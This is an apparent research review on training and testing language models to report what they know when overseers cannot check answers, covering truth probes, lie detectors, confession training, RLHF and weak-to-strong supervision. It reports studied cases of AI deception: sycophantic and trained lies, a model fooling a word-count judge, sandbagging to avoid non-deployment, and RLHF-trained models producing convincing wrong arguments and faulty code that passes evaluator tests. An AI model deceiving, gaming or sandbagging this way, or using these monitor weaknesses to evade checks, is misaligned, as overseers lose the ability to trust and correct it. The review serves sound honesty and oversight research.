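Every unsupervised and easy-trained method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The bootstrapped prompt ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, which its accuracy on arithmetic did not reveal.

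A low ratio can mean overconfidence, but the ratio also falls when the average scores for the two subjects are far apart. CCS did badly because it had learned to separate mathematics from politics, which the artificial mixture made easy. Still, a probe trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the opinions did well, so the model's activations contained the information needed to treat the two differently.

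### Why combining methods helped only partly

The researchers hoped that easy labels and unlabeled hard examples could make up for each other's weaknesses. Unsupervised methods might find several prominent features of the hard set, including truth, and the easy labels would then show which of them was truth. Combined methods sometimes did better than the others, but none did so reliably. For example, the ensembles of PCA probes avoided relying on political leaning in LIAR but not on toxicity in the news comments.

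The easy labels can only rule out features that matter in the easy set. The easy examples ask which of two numbers is larger and include no comment from a professor, so a probe that responds partly to professors can still fit those labels perfectly. When the mixed probe also trains on the hard set, CCS rewards it for tracking the professor consistently, and the easy labels do not penalize this.

The ensembles could also fail when many probes responded to the same misleading feature. One version gave every probe a vote and reversed any probe that disagreed with the group on more than half of the examples. If most probes respond to the wrong feature, these reversals strengthen its influence. Another version weighted probes by their AUROC on the easy set, in proportion to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1). A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 then gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6, but a hundred probes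 at 0.6 that share a bias would together outweigh it by about five to one if all the probes' scores are of similar size.

### What happens with fine-tuning

Canavan and colleagues did not test supervised fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so their results don't directly cover the most common way of training a model to be honest. Their easy set was also very far from the hard ones, and an overseer would probably use harder checked examples. But adding other simple datasets made little difference in early trials on the GSM8K problems.

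Other researchers have planted misleading features in fine-tuning data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained the model Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems where the user always proposed the right solution. The training responses praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the problem. After training, the model also confirmed wrong solutions. Every training response was true, but the data included no examples of how to respond to a wrong solution.

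Wichers and colleagues propose asking for the unwanted behavior during training and leaving the request out afterwards, so that the model can learn to behave that way only when asked. In a test with restaurant reviews, reviews that mentioned ambiance had high ratings in training and low ratings in testing. Telling the model during training to rate such reviews higher recovered most of the lost accuracy, but instructions that named a different feature, such as food or shoe size, helped much less. The method therefore depends on someone identifying the right feature first. It can also be sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with users who were wrong far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

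Results on one task may not hold on another. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted cues in 10% or 90% of the training data for three kinds of task. In some datasets, for example, correct answers always contained a date. Accuracy often, but not always, fell when more of the training data contained cues. Supervised fine-tuning kept accuracy higher on questions about documents, while two methods that learn from both good and bad answers did better on mathematics.

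Training a model to agree with itself, which also needs no labels, doesn't reliably remove a planted feature either. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) started with models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. For models that relied on a cue such as ambiance, the extra training reduced that reliance in about half of 173 runs, as expected by chance. For models that agreed with mistaken users, it reduced that agreement in only 25% of 174 runs. Agreement with mistaken users rose a lot in base models but hardly at all in models that had already had instruction training.

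Liu and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training with a planted feature on images. Their retraining method improved accuracy on the worst-affected group by a relative 21% on Waterbirds, but by less than 4% on a set of face images.

### Choosing which features to plant

The experimenter can start with the list of rival rules and, for each one, plant what the model would have to notice to follow it. For overseer-prediction, this could be a statement of what an expert concluded, and for the plausibility rule, a popular misconception. Features that differ between the checkable and uncheckable cases are also worth planting, because training may have rewarded the model for relying on them.

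A good score is reassuring only if the model detects the misleading feature. Methods whose scores barely changed when a solution switched to the past tense may have been robust, or the tense may have been too faint to affect them. Experimenters can check by asking the model about the feature directly, as the researchers did with political leaning. If the model can easily identify the feature and still answers correctly when the feature is misleading, the score is some evidence that the method is robust.

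It also helps if the people who develop the training method don't know which features the test will use, because otherwise they may adjust the method until it resists those features. If a second team draws 20 features at random from a long list and the method resists all of them, it could still fail on as many as 14% of the features on the list. This is the 95% upper confidence limit, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05.

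That limit does not cover features missing from the list, and some of these get into the data without anyone planting them. In the test with computer commands, 58% of the safe sequences included at least one command written by a weaker model, but none of the harmful sequences did. A method could have used that difference in style to tell safe sequences from harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues noticed and reported the difference, but an experimenter who missed it would have had no reason to break its link with the truth.

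Some features are also difficult to plant. An experimenter can rewrite a sentence about a professor so that the professor is wrong, but a model's own forecast of what the overseer will conclude isn't written in the prompt. Testing whether the model relies on that forecast still requires cases that the overseer gets wrong.

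## Testing whether the model reports what it knows

A model that reports no faults in the long program may have missed the fault at line 40,000, or it may have detected the fault and left it out. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a tester also needs some evidence of what the model knows to measure honesty.

One way to test whether a model reports what it knows is to compare its answers with and without pressure, as Hopkins and colleagues did to label lies and as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does to score honesty. This works only if the model answers honestly without pressure. If the overseer missed a fault, a model that always predicts the overseer's conclusion would report no fault both times and pass.

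Reading the conversation can also miss lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) discusses Liars' Bench, a collection of about 73,000 lies and honest responses. The best detector overall was a language model that read the transcripts, but it could not detect lies about hazardous science, where a wrong answer is a lie only if the model knows the right one. A probe trained on the benchmark itself did detect them, which suggests that the activations contained the evidence.

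The two remaining methods are using a probe to find the answer in the model's activations and using a self-report, in which the model is asked whether its answer was honest. An overseer can train either one on cases people can check and then use it on cases they cannot, so we also have to ask whether the method itself carries over.

### Models that give Bob wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that know an answer and give a different one. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was Bob. The mistakes followed rules that a careless person might use:

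| Question | When the model answers yes for Bob |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | The city is east of Greenwich |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's largest city |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

Combining twelve such tasks with eight base models, which had up to 12 billion weights, produced 96 quirky models. For each task, the easiest quarter of the questions counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

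The main experiment trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates an overseer who can label only simple cases where the model is known to answer truthfully. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either. In Bob's prompts the two answers differ, and only a probe that reads the correct one works like the direct translator in the vault example.

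The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores, using the same kind of ratio as in easy-to-hard tests. It recovered 89% when the difficulty did not change. The 75% is an average across tasks, which ranged from 92% for hemispheres to 40% for a set of science questions.

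In Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the truth, while some in later layers tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC on easy questions exceeds chance (0.5) by at least 95% of the best margin at any layer. If the best AUROC is 0.90, for example, they take the earliest layer that reaches 0.88. An overseer can apply this rule without any labels for hard questions.

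They also built an alarm that needs no examples of untruthful answers. It records the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flags any new question where the pattern is unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, though some of this performance may come from detecting Bob's name. On the question about capitals, where probes for Bob's answers and for the truth scored almost equally well, the alarm still reached 0.90 with one kind of probe.

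These results are encouraging, but the setup helped the probes in several ways. Fine-tuning on Alice's answers rewarded the model for working out the truth, and nobody can provide such training on questions without known answers. The model also had to be able to answer either way, since either name might come next. Training a model only to predict the overseer would do less to make it work out the truth. The results also depended on the fine-tuning method. Mallen and colleagues mostly trained a small set of added weights, and when they trained all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best method fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

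### Which lies a probe misses

Bob's errors are all mistakes about facts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes also transfer between different kinds of truth. They used five:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle;
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as what follows from two premises;
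- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's story;
- ethical, such as whether it was wrong to mislead a jury.

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. A probe trained on definitions, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie, which Ying and colleagues call sycophantic and expectation-inverted.

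For the sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a short biography of an expert who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they labeled the new answer a lie. Some of these answers may not be lies, because an expert's opinion is real evidence, as it was in the planted-feature tests. Ying and colleagues tried keeping only cases where the model had been confident at first, and separately only cases where it had been right, and got similar results both ways. These restrictions make honest changes of mind less likely but don't rule them out.

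In the expectation-inverted test, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements, and Ying and colleagues count a *true* statement as the lie. A probe that perfectly tracked factual truth would therefore score close to 0. The probes scored 0.55, which means they followed neither the facts nor the user's expectations very well. For someone who only wants to know whether a statement about a program is true, only the failure to track the facts matters.

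When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of data, it did well on every kind, including the two on which the other probes had failed. So the activations contain a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers in all these settings, and training on facts alone doesn't find it. But this probe's training data included labeled sycophantic lies. An overseer who lacks labels for some kind of lie can infer from this result that a general direction may exist, but still has to find it without those labels.

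An alternative is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried this with 16 kinds, and the matching probe was among the three best for only 8 of them. Several kinds were easy for many of the probes to detect, so part of what each probe learned was probably common to all deception.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant may make the problem worse. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 in the assistant version. Smaller Llama models showed the same pattern, while Qwen models showed it only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. An overseer who continues to train a model after training a probe on it should therefore retest the probe afterwards.

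### A formula that predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues also found a formula that predicts how well a probe trained on one kind of truth will work on another. Let w_A be the weights of the probe to be transferred, w_B the weights of a probe trained on the target data, and Σ the covariance matrix of the target activations, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The similarity of the two probes is then

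similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Without Σ, the formula would give the ordinary cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which treats every direction as equally important, including thousands along which the activations barely change. Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently with variances 100 and 1, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. With Σ, the formula gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the weights agree on the activation that varies more.

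Across pairs of datasets, this similarity explained 98% of the variation in the transferred probes' AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

A probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so w_A·Σw_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target data, and the whole formula is the correlation between those scores. It works so well because the target's own probe was nearly perfect on that data, with an AUROC above 0.95. How closely another probe agrees with it is therefore usually a good guide to that probe's accuracy.

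This also means an overseer cannot use the formula directly to predict whether a probe will work on uncheckable cases. The overseer can calculate Σ from the activations alone, but training the target's own probe requires labels for the target. With those labels, the overseer could measure the AUROC instead of predicting it.

An overseer could still make a weaker use of probes by training two on different kinds of checkable cases and correlating their scores on the uncheckable ones. If that correlation is r, at least one probe has a correlation of √[(1 + r)/2] or less with the ideal probe, which nobody can train. This limit is 0.71 when r is 0 and 0.5 when r is −0.5. A high r is little reassurance, since probes trained on definitions and on empirical facts could agree closely about sycophantic lies and both be wrong.

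### Negation, counting and trained lies

A probe can also be consistently wrong. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of that form. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

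One likely explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country go together, and the model combines this with the word "not" only in later layers. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms. Choosing the earliest informative layer would work badly here, because that layer is at or before the start of the range where the probes invert.

This matters for programs because "no faults" is a negated claim. An overseer might train a probe on statements like "This program crashes on an empty list" and apply it to "This program has no faults". If the probe inverted on negated statements, it would rate the false claims as the most trustworthy. Including negated statements in the training and test sets is an easy precaution, since they are just as easy to check on short programs.

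Poulis and colleagues also tested probes on tasks that need more steps. A probe trained to judge claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the model represented much of the answer, but the two-city probe failed to detect it. This result is less encouraging than the one from the quirky models, perhaps because counting over a longer list is a different computation. Mallen and colleagues' hard questions had the same form as their easy ones.

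The wording of the prompt also affects how well probes transfer. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple facts when the prompt contained only the statement, but reached 0.96 when it asked whether the statement was correct. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise found that a probe trained on bare statements could perform poorly on conversations, and introduced a version adapted to them.

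In all of these tests, either someone else wrote the statement or the model was prompted to lie. A model that has learned to lie in training is more worrying, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that such models are hard to build. A model fine-tuned to state a falsehood may come to believe it, or may repeat it without representing it as false. Cooney et al. examined seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

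Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models of their own and checked what the models believed using the reasoning they wrote before answering. One model believed the user was female. It used the feminine form for the speaker when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

They compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which guessing gives 0.5:

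| Detector | Lies from a prompt | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the tokens of the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's yes or no to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the cases where that reasoning revealed the belief.

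Some of the fall comes from the threshold at which a detector classifies an answer as a lie. The first probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary requests would exceed it, and finding a better threshold for the new lies would require labeled examples of them. The second probe gives the clearest evidence that training caused its decline, because it still scored 0.85 when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender in the same way.

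### Asking the model about its own answer

Self-reports require no access to activations, and large models can give very accurate ones without special training. When Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B about transcripts of its own lies, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

However, models of every size did better when asked whether *an AI* had lied than when asked whether *they* had. Judging a transcript doesn't require introspection, and many of these transcripts contained a threat, a role-play or some other visible reason to lie. The high scores may therefore reflect skill at reading, which would not help with the long program if nothing in the conversation suggests that the model left something out.

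The model may also be unable to report why it answered as it did. Hopkins and colleagues showed models examples in which the starred answer was always right, then starred an answer to a new question. The models chose the starred answer and gave a plausible scientific explanation for it. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's influence. In that case, training the model on labels that mark such explanations as lies would require it to report something it cannot detect. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that many of the difficulties of evaluating deception detectors apply just as much to asking a model whether it lied.

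### Confession training

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train self-reports directly. After the model gives its main answer, another message asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, explains whether the answer followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.

The main answer earns a reward for correctness, style, helpfulness and so on, while a judge model scores the confession only for honesty. Confessing doesn't reduce the main answer's reward, so a model that cheats on a programming test can keep the reward for passing and earn a second one for explaining how it cheated.

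OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks outside its training, designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts, broken instructions and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it isn't the share of misdeeds the model failed to confess. That share would be one in ten if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, and four in ten if it misbehaved in 11%.

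One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write texts with sentences of set lengths, for example alternating between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge often accepted this. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting wrong lengths in the main answers. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model reported nearly every failure.

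### Why a fault is easier to admit than to find

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this result by comparing expected rewards. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. Training on the main reward favors the trick. In the confession, though, the model can describe the trick instead of solving the task, and the judge only has to confirm the description. If the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time and a false denial half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average.

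Training favors admission when the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. The judge can be poor at finding faults itself, as long as it can recognize one that the model points out.

These invented figures show where the argument works and where it stops working:

| What the model is hiding | p | q | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence with the wrong number of words | 0.95 | 0.50 | Admission, strongly |
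| A crash at line 40,000 that one test would reproduce | 0.95 | 0.93 | Admission, very slightly |
| A security weakness that the judge cannot follow | 0.60 | 0.93 | Denial |

In the second row, the judge can easily confirm the crash once it knows where to look. But it cannot find the crash unaided, so it would usually accept a denial too, and admitting the crash earns only slightly more reward than denying it. A slight preference for vague or brief confessions could outweigh that difference. In the third row, the judge often rejects a true admission because it cannot understand the evidence, so training rewards concealment.

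OpenAI stresses that this training needs no labels for whether the model followed its instructions. Confessions can therefore be used on tasks nobody has checked, but the reward still comes from the judge's opinion. A model that predicts what the judge will accept would give honest confessions in the first row and false ones in the third. The word-count result doesn't distinguish such a model from an honest one, because both would confess in that case.

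A confession can also leave out what nobody asked about, and it cannot include what the model hasn't noticed. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer honestly the questions people ask but not those they did not think of. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model did not realize it had made, so most of them look like ignorance rather than dishonesty.

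Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model more often said clearly that it had broken an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The prompt said that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted that it had given wrong answers without explaining that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these cases as borderline, but they are important for judging honesty because anyone with an answer key could have found the wrong answers, while only the model could report its motive.

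### Did training make the models more honest?

Anthropic published experiments on honesty and lie detection in November 2025. Sam Marks, whose group ran them, distinguishes two ways that training a model to report on itself might work. The training could correct dishonest behavior directly, or it could create a separate channel, such as a specially marked part of the response, where the model is always honest even if it lies elsewhere.

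Marks considers the direct method promising. Training Anthropic's model to report its own deception raised its average honesty from 27% to 52% across five settings outside the training data. In three of these, the researchers had first trained models to lie about something unrelated to the honesty training. The honesty training thus made the models lie less about things it didn't cover, although on average they were still dishonest nearly half the time.

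He adds that the training has to include cases where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. A model that already answers that elephants are larger than mice learns nothing about honesty from being rewarded for it. A further result from the experiment in *Spilling the Beans* provides some evidence for this. According to Marks, when the researchers trained the models on only the honest admissions, and not on the false answers that came before them, the effect on other tests almost disappeared. The models had already been making those admissions.

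This condition is a serious problem for honesty on uncheckable cases. Ordinary checkable cases contain no dishonesty that comes from predicting the overseer, so there is none to correct, and the overseer would need cases like the 20 settled questions in the earlier example. Training against other kinds of lies, such as those told under a threat, might still help if models represent them in a similar way, but the probe results on sycophantic lies give reason to doubt this.

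The separate channel, a marked section where the model is meant to tell the truth, has less support. Anthropic's researchers tried giving the section its own writing style, and they also trained the model to lie in its normal answers while answering the same questions truthfully in the marked section. Neither method did better than making the model more honest in general and then adding the marked section when questioning it. Marks still expects the idea to work eventually, because models often write things in their reasoning that they leave out of their answers.

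*Split Personality Training* reports a more positive result. The researchers trained a second, honest persona that reviews the main model's output and has access to its reasoning. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit a flawed reward and hide that it was doing so, the persona detected this behavior with up to 96% accuracy. It also worked on some kinds of misbehavior absent from its training. The main result comes from one deliberately constructed model, so it is hard to know how far it extends.

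Marks doubts that OpenAI's confession training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and it is unclear whether anything in the tests gave it a reason to lie in a confession. Gabriel Wu, who worked on the OpenAI study, checked the confessions the model had missed before the training and found no deliberate omissions. Marks concludes that the training probably made the model more thorough. Wu agrees that this is possible but doesn't rule out an improvement in honesty. He also notes that the final tests used a different judge prompt from the training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the training judge's preferences.

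The two disagree more sharply about the word-count case. Wu sees it as an ordinary training task in which the model learned to deceive the judge and confession training kept it honest about doing so. To show that, OpenAI would have to run the same training without rewarding confessions and see whether the model began to hide the deception, which nobody had done when they discussed it. Wu expected confessions to be much less accurate without that reward, while Marks did not expect them to get worse during training. If Marks is right, the model learned to cheat in its answers without learning to lie about it, and the result is little evidence of what confession training can fix.

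Another useful comparison is to train on false labels. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (July 2026) reports an experiment in which models learned to guess whether a text's author was male or female. Some versions of the training data had true final answers and others had false ones. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated subjects. On questions about topics censored by the Chinese state, training changed the answers equally whether the labels had been true or false. If the researchers had used only true labels, they could have mistaken that change for transferred honesty.

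## Choosing what to do with examples nobody can check

An overseer who trains a model to be honest also has to decide what to do with the questions that nobody can check. In the example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there are 400 of these, and the overseer's own best guess would be wrong on 100 of them. There are four main choices:

| Choice | What earns reward on the unchecked questions | Main risk |
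|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Nothing | Honesty doesn't transfer, and nothing in training corrects this |
| Reward plausible answers | Answers that look right to the overseer | The model learns to be convincing |
| Copy a weaker supervisor's labels | Agreement with a supervisor that is sometimes wrong | The model learns the supervisor's errors |
| Pay without verifying | A fixed payment for an answer such as "no faults" | The model gives that answer whenever it pays best |

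Leaving out the questions nobody can check at least avoids training on wrong labels. Honest answers and predictions of what the overseer would say fit the 600 checked labels equally well. But if the overseer labels the other 400 by best guess and gets 100 wrong, predicting the overseer fits all 1,000 labels, while honesty fits only 900, even if the model knows every answer.

The drawback is that honesty on the questions the overseer left out then depends entirely on transfer, and Christiano guessed that the French experiment would fail in this form. Training for other purposes can also change the model's answers to those questions. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to be warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks and affirmed false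 beliefs more often, particularly when the prompt expressed sadness.

### Rewarding plausible answers

An overseer who knows no French can still reject some answers about the tone of a French text. If the question is whether the author is angry or sad, "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer it. A reply that the word *fin* suggests sadness does address the question, though it may be wrong. Christiano proposed rewarding answers that address the question about tone, while continuing to train on correct labels for grammar and definitions.

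The overseer can then add checks for coherence, such as comparing the claimed tone with the literal meaning of the sentence, or asking about the same phrase in several contexts. Christiano argued that there are many bad ways to answer questions, and that each stricter check removes more of them. Eventually, the only answers left are those that would pass any number of checks, including the truth. Honesty then only has to be the easiest to learn of the few rules that pass the checks.

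For example, suppose a program has three parts, and the overseer asks a model whether each part has a fault and whether the whole program has one. The four answers can be combined in 16 ways. If the program has a fault exactly when at least one part does, only 8 combinations are coherent. If the overseer can also check two of the parts, 2 combinations are left, and they differ on the part that nobody can check. Repeating these checks will not decide between them, so the outcome depends on which answer is easier for the model to learn.

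The commenter who gave a negative result a probability above 80% was wary of this proposal. The commenter said that training for answers that look right is already known to produce answers that look right but may be wrong. Coherence checks would rule out some answers but still let through coherent ones that are often inaccurate, which could hide the problem. The commenter gave plausibility training less than a 1% chance of working without help from transfer.

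Christiano replied that coherence is hard to maintain, because a model has to understand what people mean by a word like "angry", and the checks help teach it that. He also didn't think earlier failures had tested the idea, because careless raters are careless about coherence too, and nobody had asked many questions about one text and compared the answers. The commenter agreed that nobody had "really tried", but still counted the many failed half-hearted attempts as evidence against the idea.

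The commenter also pointed out that an answer can pass a check and still be wrong, although failing one shows that something is wrong. Christiano replied that passing can be enough if the main answer follows from smaller answers by a fixed rule and the smaller answers are correct. The commenter thought such rules were rare. Real programs support that view, because two parts can each work alone but fail together, so correct answers about the parts don't show whether the whole program works. Christiano also acknowledged that training might change the smaller answers to fit a false main answer.

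Coherence checks should work well against a model that says whatever sounds typical, since its answers to related questions will often conflict. They should work less well against a model that predicts what its overseer believes. The overseer judges coherence by those same beliefs, so if the overseer is careful and the predictions are accurate, the model will pass nearly every check.

### What training for approval produced

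Many developers already reward answers that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model trained to imitate human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affected people's ability to judge the answers.

The researchers used two tasks. In QuALITY, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In APPS, the model wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The models had about 7 billion weights. For QuALITY, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on public chat ratings and a specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For APPS, they rewarded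 programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

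Accuracy barely rose in any of the three settings. After training, the models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed all the evaluators' tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Before training, the model's attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% of them, even though it failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and evaluators were misled by wrong answers much less often.

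Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect in the QuALITY results may come from major bugs. They found that the reward model never received the passage, so it could not judge whether an answer was right. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of passages that average about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, roughly 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question.

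Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer Llama model and asking for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%, against 50% for guessing. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

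In a reply published with the critique, the original team said they had intended the reward models to be flawed, since people with little time cannot check a long article either. They also said they had never explicitly rewarded deception.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, but a judge without the passage is still a fair stand-in for an overseer facing an uncheckable question. However, the model being trained usually lacked the answer too, so it had no known answer to report honestly. A better test would give the model the whole passage and withhold it from the judge, which neither team did. Until someone runs that test, the programming result is more relevant, because the model learned to satisfy the kind of test that evaluators write, much as a model might learn to satisfy the overseer's five hundred tests.

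### Copying a weaker supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong training. They trained a larger student model on labels from a small supervisor model, which stood in for the human overseer and made some mistakes. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to show the best achievable score.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the same kind of ratio as in easy-to-hard tests, but it starts from the supervisor's score instead of the untrained model's:

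PGR = (student − supervisor) / (best achievable − supervisor)

A student that copied every label would have a PGR of 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Results varied by task:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
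| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels |

The confidence loss adds a training term that strengthens the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then trains a larger one, and so on. This helped on chess, but gave only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none on human preferences.

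Even so, students copied many of their supervisors' errors. With plain fine-tuning, the students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80. At most 70 of those agreements can be on correct labels, so the student must repeat at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fit the supervisor's labels more closely. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

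Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warned that the comparison may be too optimistic. A large model probably has no existing way to predict a small model's mistakes, but it learns a great deal about human mistakes from text, so it may copy a human overseer's errors much more easily. The pretraining data also contained human answers to similar tasks, which may have made the right answers easier to draw out.

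The confidence loss has a related limitation. It reinforces the student's already confident answers, which could reflect a popular misconception or an accurate prediction of what the overseer would say. Like the tests on easy and hard questions, these experiments measured accuracy and did not separately check whether the student's answers matched its knowledge.

### Behaving well only where the supervisor knows better

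A student could have a high PGR and still misbehave mainly where its supervisor is ignorant. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for this pattern. They trained students on a weak model's labels for which of two responses was less harmful. They then trained other copies with a competing goal as well, either a direct reward for preferring the harmful response or additional examples that favored helpfulness. The competing goal made the students worse at avoiding harm, and the researchers recorded where the new errors occurred:

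deception score = new errors where the student knows better and the supervisor doesn't / all new errors

A model counted as knowing the answer to a question if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

In the first experiments, nearly all the scores were around or above 0.2, and some were above 0.5. The scores rose as the gap between the two models grew. Some of this rise is expected, since a stronger student can answer more questions that its supervisor can't. But in the comparison the researchers plotted, the scores rose faster than the share of such questions.

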